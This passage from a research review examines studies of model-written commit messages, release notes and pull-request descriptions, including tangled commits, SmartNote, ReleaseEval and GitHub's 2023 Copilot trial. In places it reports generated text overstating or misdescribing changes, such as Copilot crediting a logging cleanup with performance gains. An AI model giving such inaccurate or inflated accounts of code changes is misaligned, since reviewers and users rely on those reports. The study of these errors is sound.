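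A longer message avoids this choice, since programmers can add any number of paragraphs below the first line. But many tools and prompts ask for a concise message, and many readers see only the first line in a list of commits. Someone still has to choose which changes to mention in that line, and a model that reads the whole diff may mention the timeout when the reader needed to know about the log.

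Automatic scores can encourage omissions when the reference message mentions only the main change. CommitLLM scored 0.869 on BERTScore, against 0.813 for the ordinary model, and its paper attributes the gain at least partly to shorter messages. *Brevity is the Soul of Wit* (2025) presents a system that condenses the code change before generating a message. On three measures of word overlap, it scored 16.9% higher on average than COME, an older generator. Condensing may help a model find the main change, but these scores would hardly show whether it had dropped a smaller, important one.

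### How often programmers mix changes

Tangled changes were common long before coding agents. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller reported on more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects. They considered only commits linked to an issue, because outsiders can rarely tell which changes belong together without a record of their purpose. They labelled a commit as tangled or single-purpose only if they had no doubt.

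Between 7.1% and 19.8% of bug-fixing commits were tangled, depending on the project. Later papers quote different figures for this result, probably because the original paper does too. Its abstract gives "up to 15%", a highlighted result gives 16% and the conclusion gives 20%. A longer journal version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, gives 7% to 20%.

All these figures are minimums. Herzig and Zeller could not classify 2,498 of the 3,047 bug fixes. They found 298 tangled commits, which is 10% of the total but 54% of those they could classify. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 92%. In Jaxen, the smallest project, they classified all 31 bug fixes and found five tangled ones (16%), but that is a very small sample.

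The method may also miss tangled commits whose messages omit a change, which are the ones that matter most here. Herzig and Zeller inspected the code, but in many cases the message showed that the commit was tangled, for instance by naming two issues or adding that the commit "also contains some formatting and cleanup". The tangling would be harder to spot if a programmer fixed a bug, changed something else and mentioned only the bug.

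About 73% of the tangled commits combined two tasks, and 91% combined fewer than four, so most need only one or two more clauses in the message. Zhang and colleagues, who built the *CodeFuse-CommitEval* benchmark, write that tangled commits make mismatches more common. This is plausible, but their benchmark can't measure it because they created its mismatches deliberately. They also cite the 20% figure as the share of inconsistent commits, but Herzig and Zeller counted tangled commits, some of which had messages that named every task.

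*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) covers 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labelled every changed line, and a label counted if at least three of them agreed.

| Type of line | All changed lines | Lines in production code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
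| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Spacing and layout | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement, at least one vote for "fixes the bug" | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Production code is the code that users run, as opposed to tests and examples. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The remaining lines had other kinds of disagreement.

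Only a quarter of the lines fixed the bug, but a message about the fix can cover more of the change than that, because other lines, such as tests that check the fix, serve the same purpose. Few readers would miss a separate mention of those tests. Herbold and colleagues call tangling "benign" if it does not harm a particular use of the data. For someone reading commit messages, the more worrying cases are refactorings, which appeared in the production code of 7.8% of commits, and unrelated improvements, which appeared in 2.9%.

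Those two percentages may be too low, because many of the disagreements concerned whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. Herzig and Zeller give the example of a bug caused by a misleading method name, where renaming the method is arguably part of the fix. Readers would then disagree about whether a commit message that leaves out the renaming is complete.

These counts all come from human programmers. Coding agents may well mix changes more often, since their patches tend to be larger.

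### Splitting a change before describing it

One remedy is to split a tangled change into separate commits and write a message for each. Herzig and Zeller built a program that starts with every small edit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups most likely to belong together. It estimates this from factors such as how close the edits are in the code, whether they use the same variables and whether the files have often changed together. On artificial mixtures of two commits, it put about 80% of the edits in the right group. This fell to 66% for three commits and 58% for four, even though it was given the number of groups.

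Language models seem to separate tangled changes better than earlier methods. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) presents a system of several model-based agents that discuss which edits depend on each other. It improved on the best earlier method by 44% for C# and 82% for Java. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many edits still ended up in the wrong group.

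Tests like these usually mix the changes from several real commits and check whether a tool can recover the original groups. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, object that the original grouping may not be the only sensible one, and that the score doesn't measure whether the program still works after each commit. In their example, a patch changes how much a program writes to its log and also switches its default storage system. The switch requires two edits, one to the list of available systems and one to the default setting. If these edits go into separate commits, the program fails to load after the first one, whichever edit it contains. Both edits therefore belong in the same commit, but the logging change can have its own.

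The RucTangle system has an agent group the edits, order the groups and write a message for each. It then applies the commits one at a time and checks that the project's tests can still load. If a check fails, it tries another order, then gets up to two new plans from the agent, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the checks pass. On 131 patches written by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, every history RucTangle produced passed these checks. With four other methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the histories contained at least one version that failed.

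Jiang, Kim and colleagues also tested whether split histories help other agents repair bugs. They collected 453 agent-written patches that had broken previously passing tests. With RucTangle's history, the share of successful repairs rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Better descriptions may account for only part of the improvement, because RucTangle also ran the failing tests on the intermediate versions and told the agents which commit had probably caused the failure. Histories from two other splitting methods produced much smaller gains.

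Splitting also creates more messages that could be wrong. The agent that splits a patch has to infer the purpose of each part, so it can invent a reason, as a model describing a single diff can. Loading the tests and counting successful repairs don't directly check whether the new messages are true. In one repair attempt, an agent found the correct fix but kept reconsidering it because it conflicted with a misleading commit message.

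### Reviewing split changes

People may also find split changes easier to review. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review changes to a small arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other refactored a method that all the enemies used. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The researchers had planted three bugs in the code.

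| Total per group of 14 reviewers | One tangled pull request | Two split pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |

Only the number of false alarms in the table differs statistically significantly. The difference is five comments, and a p-value of 0.03 is fairly weak evidence when the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Median review time was similar, at about 14 minutes for the tangled pull request and 13 for the split ones, and the reviewers' understanding of the purpose did not differ significantly either. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, however, participants did better on review tasks with split changes in about the same time.

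The changes in the arcade game came to only about 100 lines in seven files, so the reviewers could read everything. Splitting might help more with a patch of several thousand lines. The pull requests also had no description beyond a title, so the experiment tested only the effect of separating the code, not whether reviewers benefit from a separate, complete description of each change.

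## Release notes and changelogs written by models

Release notes summarize the commits since the previous version for readers, most of whom will never see the code. Writing them involves choosing which changes to mention, combining related ones and explaining how they affect users. For version 5.2 of esp-idf, a toolkit for programming small internet-connected devices, the maintainers had more than 5,000 commits to go through, according to *SmartNote* (Daneshyan, He and colleagues, 2025).

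Release notes are meant to leave some changes out. Earlier research that Daneshyan and colleagues cite found that most release notes list only 6% to 26% of the issues resolved in a version, so completeness is harder to judge than for a single commit.

A changelog made by pasting commit messages into a list gives users a poor account of what changed. "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" is an adequate commit message, but a user would rather read that long reports no longer fail. A model can write that accurately only if its input shows that this was the reason for the change.

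### What goes wrong in human-written release notes

*An Empirical Study of Release Note Production and Usage in Practice* (Bi, Xia and colleagues, 2020) examined 32,425 release notes from 1,000 GitHub projects. Fixed issues appeared in 79.3% of the notes and new features in 55.1%. Only 2.1% listed an action users had to take, such as backing up their data before upgrading.

They also surveyed 98 people who write release notes and 210 who use them. On a five-point scale, users agreed more strongly than writers that notes should describe fixed issues more clearly (4.04 against 3.20). Writers put more weight on qualities such as performance and security (4.04 against 3.38). A model that learns from existing notes will learn the writers' priorities, which may not suit users.

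*Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) examines 909 GitHub issues from early 2021 that had "release note" in the title and described a real problem. Most concerned how to produce, find or format the notes, but 251 complaints were about the content.

| Complaint about content | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 133 |
| Too little explanation | 21 |
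| Unwanted information | 3 |
| Wrong or broken link | 48 |
| Wrong version number, date or similar detail | 14 |
| Other incorrect information | 32 |

The last row includes wrong names for parts of the code, faulty code examples and changes that nobody had made. So users complained about missing information far more often than about false descriptions. The table counts complaints, so it doesn't give an error rate. Errors may go unreported because a user may never discover that a note left out a useful feature or misdescribed a bug.

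Automation caused its own problems even before language models. Wu and colleagues found 36 complaints about defects in release-note tools and another 26 about misconfigured tools, often set to the wrong branch or range of versions. Most such tools sort commits or pull requests by label and copy their titles. A language model may write better sentences, but it will still describe the wrong release if given the wrong commits.

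### ARENA: notes from code analysis

Moreno, Bavota and colleagues (2016), in *ARENA*, present an early system for Java projects that uses fixed rules and templates. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the commits made between two release dates and detects changes to the code, libraries, documentation and licences.
2. It ranks the code changes and describes the most important ones in template sentences.
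3. It links the commits to issues, which supply the reasons for the changes.
4. It arranges everything by category on a web page where readers can expand each item for details.

In the first of four evaluations, ten people, mostly students, compared ARENA's notes for eight releases with the projects' own. On average, ARENA's notes contained 86% of the items in the human-written notes. Moreno and colleagues attributed most of the missing items to release dates, because developers may begin work on one version before they publish the previous one.

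ARENA did worst on Lucene 3.5.0, a search library, where it missed 14 items listed in the human-written release note. Eight of those were bugs that the developers had fixed in an earlier release, so the note seems to have been wrong to list them.

In 14 of 16 evaluations, participants agreed that ARENA's additional information belonged in the notes. The two who disagreed objected to code changes listed without a purpose, which came from commits that ARENA couldn't link to an issue.

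The evaluation of ARENA tested its release notes for completeness against human-written ones but did not check its statements against the code. The paper lists correctness as a concern, but its three research questions cover completeness, importance and practical use. As with the earlier rule-based tool ChangeScribe, invented changes should be rare, but a wrong link to an issue could lead to a false reason being given for a real change.

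### SmartNote: a language model selects and rewrites

SmartNote uses GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, together with smaller programs that sort and rank the commits:

1. It collects the commits, diffs and pull requests between two versions.
2. It works out what kind of software the project is and chooses a writing style to suit.
3. A classifier assigns each commit to a category, such as a fix or a new feature, and another scores its significance.
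4. GPT-4o summarises each change from its diff and message, and combines commits that belong to the same pull request.
5. GPT-4o merges overlapping entries, updates names that changed during development, shortens the text and puts the most important categories first. SmartNote also drops entries with low significance scores.

SmartNote reads the diffs, so it could detect a false commit message. In one of its writing styles, however, it uses the original messages as entries if they meet Tian and colleagues' quality standard, which doesn't test whether a message is true. A well-written false message could therefore end up in the release note.

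Daneshyan and colleagues trained the significance classifier on 715,089 past commits, labelled by whether the projects had mentioned them in their release notes. Its output closely matched those choices. But if developers often forget to mention a certain kind of change, the classifier will learn that such changes are insignificant. The other classifier, which assigns categories, was right about 60% of the time for most of the evaluated projects and about 30% of the time for the hardest.

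Seventeen developers and researchers used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate release notes for 23 open-source projects they knew. They compared SmartNote with the original notes, DeepRelease (an older neural system that summarises pull requests) and Conventional Changelog (a popular tool that sorts commit messages by label).

| | SmartNote | Original note | DeepRelease | Conventional Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
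| Completeness | 4.00 | 3.71 | 3.39 | 2.74 |
| Clarity | 4.06 | 3.81 | 2.97 | 2.71 |
| Conciseness | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.03 | 2.52 |
| Organisation | 4.10 | 3.52 | 3.42 | 2.61 |
| Share of commits mentioned | 81% | 31% | 41% | 13% |

Over 80% of participants gave SmartNote's notes one of the top two ratings on every quality except conciseness. The paper says these participants agreed that SmartNote performed best, but the percentages don't show how many rated it above the other notes. For clarity, 84% gave SmartNote's notes a top-two rating, compared with 77% for the original notes. The published figures fit 31 completed questionnaires, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The raters didn't see the tools' names, but some may have recognised the original notes because they had looked at each project's release page, where those notes normally appear.

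Daneshyan and colleagues did not separately test factual correctness. They defined "clarity" as whether a note "accurately and understandably" reflected the changes, so its score combines accuracy with readability. The share of commits mentioned doesn't measure accuracy either, because a commit counts even if the note describes it wrongly. They write that summarising each commit separately prevents hallucinations, but they don't report how many hallucinations occurred with and without this step.

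Mentioning more commits doesn't always make release notes better. When GPT-4o wrote notes without the rest of the system, it mentioned 30% of commits, almost the same as the original notes, but its notes were rated 2.90 for completeness, against 3.71 for the originals. The groups of raters were not identical, but the gap suggests that the developers had chosen more important changes or described them more fully. One of GPT-4o's entries, for a database called QuestDB, read only "various code quality improvements". SmartNote could also cut too much. Its note for a project called Jan had two entries, and the raters preferred Conventional Changelog's, which had 16.

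### ReleaseEval: messages, commit trees or diffs

Meng, Ren and Visser (2025), in *ReleaseEval*, tested which input helps a model most. Their benchmark contains 94,987 release notes from 3,369 projects, and each model had to write notes from three kinds of input:

- **Commit messages:** a list of the messages since the previous version.
- **Commit tree:** the same messages in a text diagram that shows the branches and where developers merged them.
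- **Diffs:** the code changes themselves, with the names of the files.

The researchers tested seven language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained the three smallest on the benchmark, as well as two older models, BART and T5. All five trained models got their best BLEU scores when given the commit tree, and Ministral-8B scored highest, at 42.77. Without training on the benchmark or examples, no model exceeded 7.54, and the largest models did no better than the smallest.

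The large gain from training probably has a lot to do with format. In the paper's published example, the human reference has the headings "What's Changed", "New Contributors" and "Full Changelog", which GitHub uses when it generates release notes from pull-request titles. A trained model can raise its BLEU score considerably by learning these headings and copying the titles.

In the same example, the note that Ministral-8B wrote from the commit tree scored 66.28, and Meng and colleagues say it captures nearly all the critical changes. But it credits the first two changes to different people than the reference does. The model probably had to guess the names, because its input consisted of messages and branches. The note written from commit messages also credits the wrong people, and it gives the version as 8.23.3 instead of 8.14.4.

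Three experts rated 100 outputs from the trained Ministral-8B. They had earlier rated 1,000 of the human-written notes on the same five-point scales.

| Source of the note | BLEU | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from commit messages | 37.42 | 3.83 | 3.59 | 3.45 | 4.23 |
| Model, from commit tree | 42.77 | 4.02 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 4.23 |
| Model, from diffs | 32.79 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 4.18 |
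| Human-written | – | 3.85 | 4.08 | 4.33 | 4.74 |

The BLEU scores cover the whole test set, and the human-written notes were a different sample, so comparisons between the rows are approximate. The model's notes were about as complete as the human ones but less clear and much less concise. Notes generated from diffs were often repetitive. Some diffs were also too long for the models to read in full, though this is less of a problem for current models.

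As with SmartNote, nobody scored factual correctness on its own. The experts' definition of clarity required each update to be "clearly and correctly presented", so the low clarity rating for notes from diffs could reflect false statements, muddled writing or both. The experts were told to judge completeness by whether a note included every significant change, which is closer to what users need than the share of commits mentioned.

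### How errors in commit messages reach the release note

A model that writes from commit messages has no way to check them, so it will usually repeat their errors. Suppose that a release contains 50 commits and each message has a 5% chance of misstating its change, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times. If the release note uses only ten of the messages, the same calculation applies to those ten:

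```
At least one false among 50:  1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92
At least one false among 10:  1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40
```

If 5% of messages are wrong, a list of all 50 would contain at least one misstatement 92% of the time, and a selection of ten would contain at least one 40% of the time. The 5% is only an illustration, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The 17% is the share of incorrect messages that Lopes and colleagues found for ChatGPT in early 2023.

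| Chance that a message is false | At least one false among 50 | At least one false among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 10% |
| 5% | 92% | 40% |
| 17% | Over 99% | 84% |

Errors probably cluster rather than occur independently. One developer may use a poor tool for a whole series of commits, or the model may repeatedly misdescribe a difficult part of the code. Clustering means that fewer release notes contain errors, but the affected notes contain more of them. The average is still 2.5 errors for 50 messages with a 5% error rate.

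Including only selected commits in a release note lowers the risk of error mainly because the note makes fewer claims. Selection would help less if the most important changes were also the hardest to describe. If ten selected messages each had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error would be 65%. Merging commits also raises the risk per entry. If each of the ten entries merged three commits, and each commit message had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the 30 messages was false would be 79%. A merged entry might be vague enough to hide the error, but it would also tell the reader less.

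A false commit message can also affect which changes the model includes in the release notes. If a commit removes a function that other programs use, but its message describes the change as a cleanup, the model may leave it out. Someone who checks only the published entries won't find the omission.

Checking those entries is still worthwhile. If a developer compared each one with its diff and corrected 80% of the errors, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one false entry would fall from 40% to about 10%. That takes ten comparisons instead of 50. Wu and colleagues recommend linking each entry to its commit, issue or pull request, which makes checking easier for developers and readers. However, someone still has to look through the other 40 commits to find omissions.

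These calculations leave out errors the model adds when it rewrites the messages. If rewriting made 2% of the correct entries false, the chance of at least one error in ten entries would rise from 40% to 51%. A model that reads the diffs instead could avoid some of the errors in the messages, but it might make more of its own.

### Missing breaking changes and security fixes

The omission that causes users the most trouble is often a breaking change, which stops other programs from working with the new version until someone adapts them. Wu and colleagues found 133 complaints about missing information, of which 31 concerned breaking changes, more than any other kind. Another 11 were about missing instructions for upgrading or using the software. One developer found that a new version of Mongoose, a networking library, had changed its functions' inputs as well as their names, so updating the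 names was not enough to fix the developer's program.

A partial description can also mislead users. Version 2.0 of Keras, a machine-learning library, renamed the setting `samples_per_epoch` to `steps_per_epoch`. The release note gave the new name but didn't mention that the number now counted batches instead of samples, so a user who kept the old number would train on far more data than intended. A model summarising a commit message about the renaming could easily make the same omission.

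Developers may not realise that a change will break something. Deleting the line "Fetching report" from a log looks trivial, but a user's monitoring program might search for that line. Neither the diff nor the commit message would show this, so a model would need information about how people use the software. Even an obvious breaking change can be missed if the developer forgets to label it and the tool relies on labels. SmartNote moves breaking changes to the top of the note, but only if its classifiers identify them as breaking and significant.

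There is less evidence about security fixes. Wu and colleagues list missing information about security changes among the less frequent complaints. This may be because developers usually mention these changes, or because users don't notice when they are left out. Users notice a breaking change when their program fails, but if they don't know about a security fix, they may put off the upgrade and remain exposed.

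Studies of what release notes contain can't alone show what the notes omit. Nath (2022), in *Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes*, analysed 3,347 notes and found that entries for publicly catalogued security flaws made up 6% of the content. To tell whether developers left any out, one would also need to know how many flaws each release fixed.

ReleaseEval doesn't directly test whether models omit breaking changes or security fixes. Its prompt asks for bug fixes, new features, enhancements and "other modifications", without mentioning security or breaking changes. A better test would use releases with known breaking changes and security fixes and count how many the model's notes include.

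## AI-written descriptions on human pull requests: review time, merging and edits

Reviewers might decide faster or more favourably when a PR has a good description. GitHub records how long each PR stayed open and whether the project merged it, so researchers can compare thousands of PRs with and without generated descriptions, although these records don't show whether the descriptions were true.

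### Whether descriptions matter at all

In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) collected advice from 22 guides, blog posts and similar sources, and found eight elements a description should contain. They looked for links between these elements and review outcomes in about 80,000 PRs from 156 GitHub projects. They also surveyed 64 developers and got 57 valid responses.

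The table covers seven of the eight elements. The researchers left screenshots out of the PR analysis because they matter only for changes to what users see. "Odds" means the number of merged PRs divided by the number closed without merging.

| Element | Share of PRs that had it | Odds of merging | How often developers found it important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | 54.5% | No clear link | In most or all PRs |
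| Reason the change is needed | Not tested | Not tested | In most or all PRs |
| Link to an issue | 45.2% | No clear link after adjustment | In most or all PRs |
| Explanation of the code changes | 55.4% | 12% to 20% higher | Moderately often |
| Explanation of tests | 13.7% | No clear link | Moderately often |
| Type of feedback wanted | 16.2% | Higher, but by an uncertain amount | Least often |
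| Order in which to read the files | 6.1% | No clear link | Least often |

About 60% of the respondents called descriptions very or extremely important, but the six description elements tested explained, on their own, less than 2% of the variation in any PR outcome. These findings may be compatible, because developers also valued descriptions as a record for later readers, and a merge decision can't reflect that use.

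A request for a particular kind of feedback had the strongest positive link with merging. The paper reports a 64% to 72% increase in the odds of merging, but the coefficients in its table imply 39% to 55%. PRs with such a request also received more comments and stayed open slightly longer. A language model can't make this request unless the PR's author tells it what feedback to ask for.

Developers rated the reason for a change among the most valuable elements of a description, but the researchers could not test it. They used the language model Llama 3.1 to detect which elements each description contained, and in a check of 100 descriptions, only 30% of its "reason" labels were correct. The other labels were more accurate, but they show only that an element is present, so a false explanation of the code counts the same as a true one.

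The PRs date from 2019 or earlier, so the results reflect reviewers' responses before language models wrote many PR descriptions. PR authors were more likely to state the purpose of a large change, and more likely to write a description at all if the code was complex. PRs whose descriptions included a purpose, a code explanation or an issue link took slightly longer to close, most likely because the changes were harder to review. This complicates any comparison between PRs with long and short descriptions.

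### Copilot for Pull Requests in 2023

GitHub began a limited trial of Copilot for Pull Requests in March 2023. An author put a tag in the description to ask for a summary, a "walkthrough" (a list of changes with links to the code), a poem about the change, or all three. A bot then replaced the tag with text from GPT-4.

*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) compared PRs that used this tool with others from the same projects between March and August 2023, excluding PRs submitted by bots.

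| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of PRs | 18,256 | 54,188 |
| Merged | 84% | 71% |
| Closed without merging | 10% | 22% |
| Still open | 6% | 6% |
| Median time from opening to closing | 12.2 hours | 16.1 hours |
| Median number of comments | 0 | 1 |

The two groups also differed in other ways, so Xiao and colleagues weighted the ordinary PRs so that, on average, they resembled the Copilot PRs. For example, if a larger share of the Copilot PRs came from project members, each ordinary PR from a member would count for more. They balanced 17 characteristics, including the size of the change, the author's experience and the project's programming language, and then estimated the remaining difference between the groups.

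After this adjustment, PRs with Copilot closed 19.3 hours sooner on average, which is longer than the median PR in either group stayed open. The average difference can exceed the medians because some PRs stay open for weeks, and a modest number of these may account for much of it. The measured time also includes nights, weekends and any time when nobody is looking at the change, so the result doesn't mean that reviewers worked 19 hours less.

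The adjusted odds ratio for merging was 1.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.35 to 1.84. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as meaning that PRs with Copilot were about 1.57 times more likely to be merged. That can't be right, because projects merged about 76% of the ordinary PRs on which they had reached a decision, and 1.57 times 76% is 119%. The ratio applies to the odds:

```
Ordinary PRs:     38,639 merged ÷ 12,056 not merged ≈ 3.2
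Multiply by 1.57: 3.2 × 1.57 ≈ 5.0
Convert to share: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1) ≈ 83%
```

The estimate corresponds to a rise in the merge rate from about 76% to 83%, or about 1.1 times the original rate. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to merge rates of about 81% and 86%. This is still a useful improvement if Copilot caused it.

### Whether Copilot caused the difference

Developers chose when to use Copilot. Someone might request a summary for a finished change but not for an experiment they expected to abandon. Pull requests with summaries would then merge more often even if nobody read the summaries. The weighting can correct for this only if the measured characteristics show which changes were finished.

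Judging by the raw figures, such differences between the groups were probably large. The odds ratio was about 2.5 before adjustment, so adjusting for the 17 characteristics removed roughly half of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for unmeasured characteristics might remove more.

Differences between projects could also affect the comparison of merge rates. Copilot wrote descriptions for over half of the PRs in 50 projects, and for half or fewer in the other 96. Suppose one project merges 90% of its 1,000 PRs and uses Copilot to describe 800 of them, while another merges 65% of its 1,000 and uses Copilot for 200. Even if Copilot has no effect, 85% of the PRs with Copilot descriptions will be merged across the two projects, compared with 70% of those without. The researchers adjusted for each project's age, popularity and language, which should reduce this problem, but their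 list of adjustments doesn't include the project itself.

Some of the adjustments may also have introduced errors, because Copilot could affect the characteristics they were meant to balance. The clearest case is description length, where the median was 1,825 characters with Copilot and 343 without, so the weighting had to favour ordinary PRs with unusually long descriptions. If people write long descriptions mainly for difficult changes, as the results of Pirouzkhah and colleagues suggest, the method compared Copilot's PRs with harder ones, which would make Copilot look faster than it was. Matching the number of changed lines wouldn't fully solve this, because a short change can be difficult.

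Adjusting for the number of comments could hide an effect of the summaries. Each additional comment by the author was associated with almost 39 more hours before closing. If a clear summary saves the reviewer from asking a question, the author has one less reply to write and the PR may close sooner. But the weighting compares PRs with similar numbers of comments, so it removes some of that benefit from the estimate. Adjusting for a PR's purpose has the same problem, because the researchers classed a PR as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and Copilot's summary might well have added one.

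Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other differences between the groups, and that early users may not be typical. Their recommendation that projects adopt the tool is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. A trial that offered generated descriptions for a randomly chosen half of PRs would avoid most of these problems.

The size of the effect is also doubtful for another reason. Copilot's summaries and walkthroughs mainly explain the code changes, and in the older PRs such explanations were associated with 12% to 20% higher odds of merging, much less than the 57% increase for Copilot. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and projects and many ordinary PRs already had an explanation, though those explanations should, if anything, have made Copilot's advantage smaller.

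Even if Copilot did speed up merging, this could be because reviewers understood the changes better or because they checked them less. For example, a reviewer who reads the description "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" may approve the change without noticing that it also removes a log line. The PR would merge quickly and without comments, just as it would if the reviewer had understood it fully from an accurate description. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count later bug fixes and reverts of the merged changes, which Xiao and colleagues did not do.

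### What authors changed in the generated text

GitHub keeps earlier versions of a PR description, so Xiao and colleagues could also see how people edited Copilot's text. They narrowed the sample in several steps:

1. They began with the 17,177 Copilot PRs that had merged or closed.
2. In 3,935 of these, someone had edited the description after first adding a Copilot tag.
3. They removed those in which the author had used the same tag again, often to get a new text after adding commits. This left 730.
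4. In 311 of the 730, people had changed the generated text itself, in a total of 1,437 revisions.

The researchers then labelled the kinds of edit in each of the 311 PRs, which could have more than one label.

| Edit | Number of labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted some of the text | 95 | 22.9% |
| Reworded it | 86 | 20.8% |
| Removed a whole part, most often the poem | 72 | 17.4% |
| Replaced it with their own text | 61 | 14.7% |
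| Rearranged it or switched to another type of Copilot text | 51 | 12.3% |
| Added missing changes or context | 25 | 6.0% |
| Wrongly counted as an edit | 24 | 5.8% |

The labels describe what people did to the text but not why, so they can't give an error rate. Deleting a poem is a matter of taste, but some of the published examples look like corrections. One author changed "unused methods" to "duplicate method definitions", which gives a different reason for removing the methods. Another changed the name of a setting, although Copilot may have had it right if the author later renamed the setting in the code. A third crossed out an entire summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time".

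Other edits removed claims that the code could hardly support. In software for self-driving vehicles, one change reduced the number of unimportant log messages. Copilot wrote in the description that this improved the readability and performance of the lane-change planner, and the author deleted superfluous claims of this kind.

People also added their own information alongside Copilot's text. Of the 600 labels for this material, 22.8% were for standard text from the project's template, 22.7% for links to issues or other documents, 12.8% for the intent of the PR and 9.2% for testing. Links and intent are among the elements that developers in the later survey valued most.

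In one example, pointing at a country in a chart's legend was supposed to grey out the others. Copilot wrote that the change used one list of data instead of another so that the names matched. The pull request's author replaced this with a description of what had gone wrong on the screen, although Copilot's version might well have been accurate.

### Why few corrections don't prove accuracy

The 311 PRs are 1.8% of those that had merged or closed, but the other 98% did not necessarily have accurate descriptions. Xiao and colleagues excluded 3,205 PRs because the author had used a tag again, and some of those authors may have done so because the first text was wrong. The original search also looked for the phrase "Generated by Copilot" in the description, so it probably missed PRs whose authors disliked the text enough to delete all of it.

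An author can leave a false description unchanged without having read it. Some projects put Copilot's tag in the template for every new PR, so the generated text appeared whether or not the author wanted it. In one published example, the summary was in a section that readers had to click to open. Unedited text in the logs from JetBrains' editor may also have gone unread. Xiao and colleagues did not check a sample of the unedited descriptions against their diffs, so their study can't show how accurate those descriptions were.

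### Studies of later tools

GitHub Copilot, GitLab Duo and Bitbucket AI can now generate PR descriptions, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). No published study seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison with current versions of these tools. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the kinds of errors that authors corrected in 2023 may be much rarer today. It is still hard to separate the tool's effect from the author's choice to use it.

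Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, searched GitHub in January 2025 and found 28,004 PRs (21,933 in another passage of the paper) with standard text showing that Copilot had helped to create them, mainly by writing the description. This text matches the wording from the 2023 trial, so the two collections probably overlap. In one PR with 30 commits, the developer explained that they were leaving the description to Copilot because there were so many changes. If an author finds a change too large to describe, reviewers would also struggle to notice what the description omits. Tufano and colleagues were impressed by the summaries they saw, but did not count the errors.

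Most other studies concern different kinds of AI help. Collante, Abedu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process*, found that PRs whose text showed GPT use merged in a median of 9 hours, against 23 hours for others. People had mostly used GPT to improve or fix code. The gap shrinks from about 60% to roughly 40% in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for only four characteristics, such as the size of the change and the age of the project. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) links better-structured descriptions to faster responses in PRs written by coding agents, but warns that simpler changes or better code might explain this.

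AI reviewers, which comment on a change instead of describing it for the author, have had mixed results. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, a tool introduced in February 2025 that can give the person deciding on a PR a short report about it. Reviews of human PRs became more efficient, but PRs from automated accounts, most of them rule-based, took longer to merge. Submissions also rose sharply at first, so maintainers had more work overall.

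*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average time to close a pull request at the appliance maker Beko rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an AI reviewer, although the trend differed between projects. Developers marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, so at least some of the extra time probably went into changing the code. Review time can therefore rise because people are finding problems or fall because they are missing them.

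## Coding agents' descriptions of their own pull requests

When a coding agent writes both the code and the description, there may be nobody who knows the change well enough to notice an error, whereas someone who asks Copilot to describe their own code knows the change and can correct the text. Most studies of agents' descriptions use the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin, and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent).

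Data collection for AIDev ended on 1 August 2025, so results based on it describe agents that are now more than a year old. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 fairly popular projects because it includes the diffs and reviews. Codex wrote about 65% of these PRs and Claude Code just over 1%, so an average across all five agents mainly reflects Codex.

### Scoring 23,247 descriptions

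Gong and colleagues kept the 23,247 closed PRs in that smaller set that had a permissive licence and one of the six most common purposes. They combined the three checks described earlier, on length (scope), kinds of file (file type) and wording (task type), into a score from 0 to 1.

```
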